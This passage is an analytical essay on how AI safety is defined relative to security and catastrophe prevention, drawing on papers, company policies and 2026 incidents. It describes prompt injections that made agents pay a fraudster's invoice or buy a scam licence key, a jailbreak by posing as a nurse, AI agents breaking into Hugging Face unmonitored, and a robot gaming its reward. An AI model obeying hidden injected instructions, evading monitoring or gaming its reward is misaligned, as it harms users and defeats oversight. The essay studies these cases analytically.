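Qi and colleagues also distinguish the fields by what each protects. Safety protects the world from the system, and security protects the system from attackers. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer Chinese terminology, relies on this distinction. It often classifies cases the same way as the intent criterion, but the two differ when a hacker crashes a car. The cause is an attack, but the car harms the people around it. Qi and colleagues therefore place the break-in under security and the injuries under safety,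 whereas the intent criterion has to put the whole event under one or the other.

### Whose intent counts

The criterion works well when everyone involved either wants the harm or doesn't. It gets into trouble when different people intend different things.

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British defence and security think tank, describes a hypothetical small business whose AI agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that instructs the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money. Similar attempts have already happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found a fake online software manual with instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence key from a scammer. When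 Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 different models, the agent paid with four of them.

If the fraudster's intent counts, this prompt injection is a security failure, and Lin and colleagues classify it that way. But neither the business nor the agent's developer intended the payment, and a hostile invoice is surely one of the "uncertainties in inputs" in their definition of safety. The case falls outside AI safety only if "unintended" means "intended by nobody at all". Amodei and colleagues describe an accident from the designer's side, as a harmful and unexpected result of a system designed for another purpose. On that reading, a successful attack can also be an accident.

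Not all companies follow Lin's classification either. In March 2026 OpenAI started a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting problems, alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The safety programme covers prompt injection by third parties if the attack works at least half the time. Reports of users reaching data or features beyond their permissions go to the security programme. OpenAI adds that its staff may move reports between the programmes, which suggests that it expects some to be submitted to the wrong one.

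The law has a similar difficulty. British rules reimburse some victims whom a fraudster has deceived into making a payment. RUSI points out that the rules do not specify what happens when the fraudster deceives only the software. The bank could also argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent the power to make it, although agreeing to pay an invoice does not seem to include agreeing to follow instructions hidden in it.

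A different problem arises when the person who defeats the safeguard is also the one who gets hurt. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how far she can exceed the dose on a medicine's label. It refuses, so she pretends to be a nurse. It then gives her a wrong answer, and she ends up in hospital. She meant to get past the refusal but not to be injured. Lin and colleagues put jailbreaks under security, with attackers in mind, and wrong medical advice under safety when the user isn't hostile, so her case falls partly under each. Qi and colleagues admit a grey area here, because casual users sometimes give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun.

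A security researcher can answer that the refusal was part of the system, so anyone who defeats it has damaged the system's integrity, whether or not harm follows. Qi and colleagues defend this way of thinking. They argue that the answers people extract from today's models may do little damage, but that studying how guardrails fail prepares developers for models whose answers could do much more. That is a good reason for security researchers to study jailbreaks, but the woman's injury is still a safety matter, and ISO and IEC's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" seems to describe her behaviour better than "attack" does.

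What people call her may affect who is held liable. Qi and colleagues say, with caveats, that an American court could hold a company liable if it had no guardrails and its model caused harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user got round the guardrails, the court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link. They have in mind users who want to use a model for harm, but a company could try the same argument against a patient who told a small lie.

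Training data can cause harm even when no attacker has planted material in it, as usually happens in data poisoning. For example, the data might include a humorist's page of fake first-aid tips, and the model might later repeat one as real advice. Amodei and colleagues list poorly curated training data among the causes of accidents. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) classifies a problem as one of safety if no attacker has corrupted any step between the data and the output, so it would also treat this case as a safety problem.

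The criterion gives a clear answer if somebody knows the humorist's intentions, but a developer who finds the bad tip usually won't. The same words from a saboteur would have the same effect on the model, and the developer would need to respond in the same way, such as by checking where the data came from and removing the page. In one case, people who searched Google for "Jewish baby strollers" got antisemitic images, allegedly because of an organised hate campaign. This was an attack if there was a campaign and an accident if the images had simply accumulated, but the people who saw them would have been no better off if it was an accident.

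Some agents attack a system without any human telling them to, as in the break-ins of 2026. Lin and colleagues name criminals, states and malicious insiders as examples of adversaries, and they put misaligned objectives under safety. Villa and colleagues more explicitly limit security to malicious actors "other than the model itself". By that definition, the attack on Hugging Face was an accident, even though Hugging Face had to deal with it as a security breach.

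One could instead say that the agent has its own intentions, which would make the event an attack. But this would also move the developers' failure to control their own agent out of AI safety, the field where Lin and colleagues most want to keep it.

The message example suggests that, for an engineer choosing a defence, a better test than intent is whether the threat adapts to that defence. Unlike noise, Eve can recompute a checksum, and so can a capable agent, whether or not it has anything that deserves to be called intent. Some of the accidents that Amodei and colleagues described already involve such adaptation. A robot that switches off its vision to earn its reward has found a gap in its designers' rules, and designers who want to prevent that have to consider the worst case, as security engineers do.

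### Sorting causes and sorting harms

People who favour the intent criterion can accept much of this and reply that they are sorting causes, not harms. Lin's slides give the example of dangerous medical advice: developers should improve the training if the advice comes from biased training data, but check and filter what the model reads if it comes from a prompt injection. The slides also place intent on a scale from hardware failure through negligence to targeted attack, so Lin doesn't treat every case as purely accidental or purely intentional. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, separates attacks from unintentional failures for a similar reason: "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines".

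Separating harm caused by accidents from harm caused by attackers also makes test results easier to interpret. Critics sometimes cite jailbreaks as proof that safety training doesn't work. Qi and colleagues reply that the training does reduce accidental harm, and that its failure against attackers is a separate finding. A single "safety" score would hide the difference between these two results.

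Even so, sorting defences by intent is less neat than its supporters suggest, because the same defence can stop both attacks and accidents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company rule that refunds above $50 need approval. An attacker might trick an agent into breaking the rule, or the agent might break it by mistake. Payment software that blocks unapproved refunds above $50 prevents both. Hong and colleagues examined the rules in three sets of tests for agents and found that ordinary software could enforce 74% of them, nearly always with simple checks. They decided not to sort the rules into safety and security, because forcing each into one category "obscures more than it clarifies".

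Their result is limited to agents with narrow jobs, such as airline customer service, where a company can write down what the agent must never do. No simple check can establish whether a chatbot's medical advice is correct, and the difference between a badly trained model and a manipulated one matters more there. But a rule that the invoice agent may pay only bank accounts the owner has verified would guard against both the fraudster's hidden text and an accidental misreading of the account number.

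Some safety engineers reject the division by intent. Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, defines safety in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* as the absence of losses, whether inadvertent or intentional. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson describe the basic task of security professionals as preventing losses too. For example, an operator might leave a valve open because a sensor has failed or because a saboteur has faked its reading. In either case, the plant's designers want to prevent one false reading from causing an explosion.

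A definition can also keep the distinction while including security within safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) makes safety the overall aim and treats a prompt injection as a security failure that can cause a safety harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) allows for threat modelling, the study of who might attack a system and how, within a larger safety assessment. The security team still uses its own methods, but someone has to combine its results with the rest, because a business deciding whether to trust the invoice agent needs to know how often money will go to the wrong account for any reason.

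### Why security incidents need separate handling

The practical case for separating security from safety is clearest in incident reporting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has drawn up a common framework for reporting AI incidents. *Safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's AI website that gives its authors' own views, argues that the framework lacks information that security teams need.

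Publishing the details of an accident usually helps others avoid a similar one, but publishing the details of a flaw that an attacker has found may also help the next attacker. Security teams therefore want to know how easily someone could repeat the attack, how many people know about it, and which other products share the faulty part. Publicity does little extra harm if attackers already know about the flaw, but if hardly anyone does, it may be better to keep it secret until the vendor has fixed it.

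Conventional software has a system for disclosing flaws. A vendor that accepts a report of a flaw can reserve an identifier for it in a public catalogue and publish the entry later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) calls the number of days between reservation and publication the "disclosure gap", during which the vendor knows about the flaw and the public doesn't. AI companies are less well prepared. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that only 18% of 264 AI vendors explicitly mention AI security in their disclosure documents.

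The OECD article also warns against requiring a detailed account of an attack in every report, because people reporting a robot injury or a violation of someone's rights would face pages of irrelevant questions. It proposes either extra fields that apply only to security incidents or a parallel process for incidents flagged as security incidents. Some designers of reporting systems leave security out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, covers safety and rights incidents but not cases where outsiders compromise a system, although it notes that the two kinds of incident can be related.

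This is a good argument for handling security separately, but it doesn't show that security lies outside AI safety. A subgroup can need separate handling, and the OECD article itself says that one may view security as a subgroup of safety.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, which the conventional system limits by assuming that a fix is coming. Some AI flaws, including many prompt injections, have no complete fix, so secrecy "until the vendor has fixed it" could last indefinitely. Meanwhile, the invoice agent's owner needs to know that hidden text can redirect payments. A vendor could reasonably withhold the exact wording of a working attack, but would find it hard to defend hiding the danger from customers who could switch the agent off.

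The people who receive a report also cannot always tell which process it belongs in. The OECD article therefore calls for a clear route from "AI safety incident" to "AI security incident". In one of its examples of an accident, for example, a British traffic camera read the lettering on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and an unrelated driver was fined. The error was unintentional, but anyone who read the report then knew how to get a driver fined deliberately by wearing a shirt printed with their plate number.

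## Safety as the prevention of catastrophe

AI safety can also be defined as preventing catastrophes, whether or not anyone intends them. These catastrophes are usually human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, or mass killing by people who use AI to build weapons. This definition excludes the office robot that tries a wet mop on an electrical socket, because the worst likely result is a ruined robot or an injured cleaner. It does cover a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help, even though the terrorist intends to kill people.

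In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call this view the Catastrophic Conception and say it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They find it even in sources that begin with a broader definition. Wikipedia's article, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future.

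In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community of people who hold this view. They describe AI safety practitioners as generally interested in "preventing catastrophic long-term events precipitated by the deployment of machine learning systems". They trace the community's ideas to the study of existential risk, to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and to longtermism (the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority). Community members meet on web forums, advise each other on careers, forecast AI progress, publish research and run prize competitions.

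Ahmed and colleagues describe one community, which doesn't settle what "safety" should mean. Published research on AI safety is broader. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, reports a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers, published up to November 2023, in which only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. The review probably understates interest in extinction, since that community does much of its thinking on forums. But it shows that many researchers used "safety" for engineering faults and cybersecurity.

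Governments also used the narrow meaning. Crooked Timber (2023), an academic blog, complained that the British government's AI safety summit that year did not address errors that had already caused people to lose their state benefits or asylum claims.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

Applying this definition requires a threshold, and AI companies have set some. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses severe harm in its definition of systemic risk. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, used almost the same figures in its examples of catastrophe. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, referred to severe harm without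 giving a number. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised these documents. Some laws also set thresholds, which differ from the companies'.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three kinds of capability met these conditions: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The same revision dropped the risk that models will manipulate people's opinions, leaving it to OpenAI's product rules.

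Most privacy violations and injuries to users, including a single death caused by a chatbot's advice, fall far below the threshold. If a company leaked the conversations of 100 million people, and the leak cost each of them $500 in fraud and wasted time, the total would be $50 billion, which is still below the threshold.

Harms spread across many separate incidents are harder to classify. If a chatbot has a billion users and its medical advice seriously injures one in 200,000 of them, it injures 5,000 people, as many as a disaster of the size OpenAI has in mind. But people got bad medical advice long before chatbots, so this risk might not meet the "net new" condition. OpenAI's criteria therefore depend on the kind of harm as well as its size.

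OpenAI's framework says that the company's "safety stack" also deals with many lesser harms, and that the company set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. This is a decision about priority, and a company can use such a threshold without defining safety as only the prevention of catastrophe.

### Small failures as warnings

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and its known costs were far below OpenAI's threshold, yet it helped change the company's policy on severe harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the policy because of the break-in and because of signs that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the framework's highest level of hacking ability. OpenAI had underestimated the model that escaped and so had not monitored it.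 The company now requires monitors that check every token (a small piece of text that a model processes) when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The monitors use about 20% more computing power.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An agent with that ability that ignored its limits could do much more damage than the agents did in July.

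Failures are hard to sort by severity because the same fault can have small or large effects depending on what the system can reach. Prompt injection could make an agent that handles a small business's bills pay one fraudulent invoice, or make an agent that runs a power grid cut off a city's electricity. Researchers who ignored the smaller failure might not find the fault until a vulnerable agent was already running the grid.

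Supporters of the narrow definition can accept that small failures may warn of larger ones. Seismologists study small tremors for what they may reveal about large earthquakes, but they aren't expected to repair the damage. Similarly, a safety researcher could study a leaked inbox for what it reveals about larger failures and leave compensation for its owner to a data-protection lawyer. This division of work is coherent, but researchers in the narrow field would still have to monitor most of the failures that the broad field would count, since nobody knows in advance which of them are warnings.

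### High stakes and neglect

The most familiar argument for a narrow definition of AI safety is that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as extinction at 5%. Even if the true chance were fifty times smaller, one in a thousand, the expected loss among eight billion people would be eight million lives. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people judge such risks in public debate, refers to the principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously.

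But multiplying a harm by its probability gives a reliable result only if the probability is reliable, and for an event without precedent the probability is largely guesswork. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) argues for paying less attention to the maximum possible harm and more to how societies build AI into their institutions, because any future disaster would have to develop from there. A reasonable reply is that an unknown probability should not be treated as zero, but this only shows that extinction deserves a lot of attention, not that smaller harms fall outside AI safety.

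Another argument for focusing AI safety on catastrophe is that the problem is neglected. Privacy and security already have professions, laws and budgets. Data-protection authorities fine companies, and large banks have security teams. Far fewer people work on how to control a system more capable than they are, so one more researcher may do more good on that problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan, though sceptical about extinction, agree that societies prepare too little for rare disasters. They cite a 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank. The report warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments didn't pay, and even after Covid they funded only a fraction of what was needed, apparently because voters reward spending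 on relief more than on preparation.

The neglect argument has weakened as the field has grown. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and research, found that the field once had one main donor, but government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 as institutes in Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere joined. Venture investors have also put about $268 million into safety startups. Security has a large workforce, but much of it seems not to have caught up with AI, since few AI vendors mention AI security in their disclosure documents.

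How neglected a problem is, like how much is at stake, affects which problems to fund first, but supporters of the narrow definition can still connect neglect with scope. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who reject that definition, point out that a field's boundaries affect which research gets priority and which experts politicians listen to. If people donate to "AI safety" because they fear extinction, a broader label may send their money to problems that already have other funding. This worry is reasonable, but donors can address it by naming the problem in the grant agreement. A narrow label would also put privacy researchers at a disadvantage in the same way.

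### Different methods

Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers corrected the cause. Nobody could do this after human extinction, so people who work on the worst risks rely on methods that are of little use to a data-protection lawyer: forecasts, tests of what a model is capable of doing, and theories about systems that don't exist yet.

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) applies the point about expertise to organisations. He asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects people from physical harm at work, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no agency or profession could do all that, and that the people who stop criminals from making bioweapons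 probably shouldn't also check whether image generators reflect ethnic diversity.

That is a good reason to have several teams, but the safety administration also employs different experts for falls, chemicals and noise. Kasirzadeh points out that aviation, nuclear power, medicines and cybersecurity each developed their own science but share the principles of building in backups, monitoring continuously and revising the rules as evidence comes in. Nuclear engineers have designed against meltdowns for decades with few meltdowns to learn from.

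Defining AI safety strictly by method would also split up the narrow field of catastrophe prevention. A company needs biologists to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and people who can interpret the model's internal workings to find out whether it hides its goals. These specialists have little in common besides the aim of preventing large-scale disasters.

### Safetywashing

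A broad label may also help companies pass off ordinary product work as safety progress. If "safe" includes "accurate", a company that trains a larger, more accurate model can claim to have made AI safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far common safety benchmarks (standard tests) allow this. Many of these researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns about extinction risk.

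The capabilities score is calculated from a table, *B*, of 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. Each model has a row and each test has a column. After the columns are put on a common scale, PC₁ is the weighting of the tests that spreads the models out the most. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total, *B* · PC₁. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table.

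They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college admission tests have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low.

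| What a higher score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers by human standards (alignment) | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Fewer common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| More correct answers to hard science questions, used to study the supervision of advanced AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Better knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Fewer stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
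| More resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, so a company could raise them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which has reported results on one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure. The benchmark's designers included that part to check ordinary question answering, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

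The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, the score is the square of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy *p*, plus *p*(1 − *p*). A model with 60% accuracy and 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model with 95% accuracy and 85% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575. The second model gets the better score although it is worse calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that used only the gap.

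These results confirm the worry about product work but give little support to a boundary based on severity, because a company can present capability gains as safety progress under either a narrow or a broad definition. Benchmarks for alignment and the supervision of advanced AI, which are central to the narrow field, were among the easiest to improve by making models more capable. Most bias benchmarks, which a narrow definition would exclude, did not have this weakness.

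Ren and colleagues instead draw the boundary by measurement, defining AI safety as research goals that are separable from general capability. Under this definition, if a model stops giving patients the wrong dose because it has become more capable, patients are safer, but the improvement does not count as progress in AI safety. Ren and colleagues might reply that the improvement needs no special effort because it will come with the next model anyway, and that the same model will contain more knowledge useful for making weapons. Their definition is therefore better for deciding what to research than for deciding whether a product is safe to use. Their figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and they recommend measuring again as training methods change.

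### Allies who mean different things

By March 2024, people were using "AI safety" for everything from extinction to the ethnic mix in AI-generated images. Albergotti's main worry was that disputes over the images would turn politicians against safety work on bioweapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction, told him that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on extinction risk, wanted people to be precise and say "deepfakes" if they meant deepfakes.

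Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the British government's institute had tried to narrow it in 2023. Albergotti, however, wrote that for most of the previous decade only a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term. Both accounts may be accurate, since they describe different groups, so neither side can claim the term by having used it first.

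Some people who fear extinction also worry about what they call conflationary alliances, whose members agree on a word but not on its meaning. For example, one member might want chatbots to refuse to write abuse, while another wants an international halt to the most advanced AI. Both could sign a petition for "safe AI". If the government then passed a law against abusive chatbots, it could say that it had acted on AI safety, though the second member would have gained nothing. Yudkowsky speculated that people who work on bias were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction.

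The narrow campaign has too few supporters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the field's old belief that a small group of very clever people could save the world on their own. A coalition can also avoid most of the confusion by agreeing on measures, such as a particular test before release, and leaving the word "safety" out of the text.

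Defining AI safety narrowly, as the prevention of catastrophe, does not guarantee agreement within the field. Kapoor and Narayanan think the whole internet could fail for a long time, with terrible results, but they reject the arguments for extinction risk. They would belong to the field under this definition and still oppose much of what its other members want.

### Competition for attention

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that warnings of extinction can be sincere and still be wrong and counterproductive, and that the media favour them over better-grounded concerns. Their main example is press coverage in 2026. The break-ins by AI agents that summer got a few headlines. The media paid far more attention to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

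Kapoor and Narayanan explain this by distinguishing concern from salience. Many people tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but in Gallup's polls only about half a percent name it, or advancing technology generally, as the most important issue. Extinction is frightening enough to get people's attention, whereas hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people.

The example doesn't quite prove that one subject displaced the other. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the dispute that Coxon's resignation had intensified, also covered the break-ins. Some people may have heard of Hugging Face only because of Coxon.

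Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

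The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second of these increases was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. In every group in the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

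In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found an increase of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The drop was therefore probably a fluke, though one failed replication doesn't rule out a small effect.

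*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes too far in treating the distraction claim as refuted. The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least immediately afterwards. But Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint is about the media, where coverage of one danger can displace coverage of another even if readers worry about both. Testing their claim would require counting the news stories, parliamentary hearings and grants on each subject before and after a warning like Coxon's.

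## Safety as the prevention of all harm from AI

The broadest definition of AI safety covers all harm from AI, regardless of how large the harm is or who, if anyone, intended it. It includes a cleaning robot that injures someone, a terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help and a bank whose software unfairly refuses loans to Black applicants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this view, which they call the Safety Conception. They hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.

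The broad definition of AI safety as the prevention of all harm from AI describes a field of research, not a property of a system. A funder can use it to decide that a project on biased loans counts as AI safety research, but a bank can't use it to determine whether its loan software is safe. Much of the trouble with the definition comes from confusing the field with the property.

### What researchers already assume

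Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception. As evidence they quote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, CSET, the US AI Safety Institute and Wikipedia, but these sources define the field differently. The first two describe it in terms of unintended behaviour, which excludes deliberate misuse by terrorists, and the US institute refers to the risks of "advanced AI". Only Wikipedia's opening definition covers accidents, misuse and other harm. The quotations show that researchers commonly describe their work as preventing some sort of harm, which is a weaker claim than the Safety Conception.

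Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think researchers often fail to act on the definition they profess. Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which is the definition people believe they follow, from the operative concept, which is the one that actually guides them. A conference organiser might say that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, then turn down every talk on bias as off topic. So Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is mostly about how the field ought to work.

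### Choosing a definition for its purpose

They start from the premise that people should choose the most useful definition, an approach known as conceptual engineering. They want a definition of AI safety to explain why the research that everyone already counts as AI safety belongs together, and to help reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

Research accepted as AI safety ranges from philosophy about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power to software that spots unusual inputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the common aim of this research is to prevent harm. They say that preventing catastrophe can't be what unites it, because most technical work consists of experiments on present models and applies to small harms as much as to large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. They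 also deny that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, since that would exclude both the philosophy and proposals for laws, such as licences for the largest models.

A model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text it was trained on, which is a good reason for the people who study these problems to talk to each other. But this shared source doesn't show that both problems belong within AI safety, because the model's ability to write a sonnet comes from the same text.

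Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the broad definition would reduce harm by comparing three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects and advises politicians purely according to what would prevent the most harm from AI. The second does the same but considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. They expect the first to do best, because the other two exclude some useful projects and some knowledgeable people without considering their merits.

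They add that a focus on future catastrophe encourages gatekeeping. If two papers reported similar and equally good experiments on a present model, but only one claimed that the results will carry over to much more powerful systems, only that paper would count as AI safety. Researchers who already believe in the narrow definition are the most likely to add such a claim.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophe would keep its priority in a broadly defined field of AI safety if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it doesn't.

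The unrestricted community wins the comparison partly because it is described as ranking projects by the harm they would prevent, and no definition can make people do that. A field with a broad name could still spend most of its money on whatever its largest donor fears. A narrow field also does less damage than the comparison suggests if other fields cover the remaining harms. For example, a privacy conference can accept the paper on leaked medical records that a conference on catastrophe has rejected. The point about politicians is harder to answer, because a minister who wants advice on "AI safety" will probably invite people who use that label and may never hear from privacy researchers.

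### Bias, privacy, misuse and stolen weights

On the Safety Conception, AI safety includes research on bias, privacy, surveillance and economic harm as well as on terrorism, warfare and agents that escape control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study any of these topics to publish in the same places, and funders to consider projects that never mention catastrophe. They also say AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

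The last recommendation, to merge the fields, doesn't follow from the definition, because fields can share an aim and stay separate, as the departments of medicine do. According to Albergotti, people who worked on bias and surveillance until recently saw their fields as entirely separate from AI safety, so a merger would also need their agreement.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss security at length, but their definition covers much of it. They count research on how well models resist manipulated inputs as AI safety, and they name large-scale cybersecurity breaches among the catastrophic harms. The definition handles the theft of model weights less neatly. If a company secures its weights to stop a rival from copying them, it is preventing harm by a thief, not by the AI system, so research on how to secure them wouldn't count as AI safety. The same research would count if its aim were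 to keep the model away from people who would use it to write malicious software. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept this result, since they allow a project to belong to several fields, but a security team may find it odd that whether its work counts as AI safety depends on which thieves it is trying to stop.

### What the published research covers

The 383-paper review that Kasirzadeh cited against the focus on extinction gives the broad view some empirical support. For this review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023. They looked for papers about AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", together with a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117, including some that were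 not peer reviewed, by following citations from eleven influential works. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

They sorted the remaining papers by the risks that each addressed:

| Type of risk | Papers | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers: errors on messy or unusual data | 110 | 23.2% |
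| Lack of monitoring: nobody can see how the system reaches its decisions | 72 | 15.2% |
| Misspecification: wrong requirements or poor design choices | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control: the system's goals differ from people's | 57 | 12.0% |
| Unsafe exploration: dangerous trial and error during learning | 54 | 11.4% |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | 10.3% |
| Changing conditions after training | 47 | 9.9% |
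| Undesirable behaviour, such as a system that rewrites itself or resists correction | 20 | 4.2% |

The counts add up to 475 because some papers have more than one label. Attacks, the category closest to security, appear in 49 of the 383 papers, or about 13%. Robustness to messy data and changing conditions accounts for a third of all labels. The review gives no figure for privacy because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh place some privacy violations under monitoring and others under misspecification.

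The search terms affected these results. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so it brought in papers about classifying data that contains wrong labels. The reviewers didn't search for "secure", "private" or "fair", so the review measures only how much AI security research uses the vocabulary of safety, not how much exists. The small last category also leaves out some work relevant to catastrophe. Research on the mismatch between a system's goals and people's is counted under lack of control, although many who fear extinction consider that mismatch the central problem.

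The papers also do not closely match the security professionals' concerns. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classify only seven as real-world testing, and most of the rest propose algorithms, simulations or frameworks. A researcher can improve a classifier's performance on noisy data without learning whether a product has hurt anyone.

Kasirzadeh sees a political advantage in the broad reading, because people who will never agree on the probability of extinction can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. Agreement is harder to find on bias, which a broad definition also includes.

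Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, up to July 2025. Privacy fell mainly under ethics and security under safety. The list of risks for the ethics papers has a category for private information, and almost all the research on collecting data without consent is in those papers. The list for the safety papers has a category for attacks but none for privacy. The division is becoming less clear, as ethics researchers have also studied jailbreaks and poisoned training data, mostly since 2024.

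The two researchers also measured how similar the titles and abstracts were. Over the years, the safety papers became more like the average ethics paper, but the ethics papers did not become more like safety papers in the same way. This fits the idea that AI safety is widening, though the researchers warn that the cause may instead be AI writing tools making all papers sound alike.

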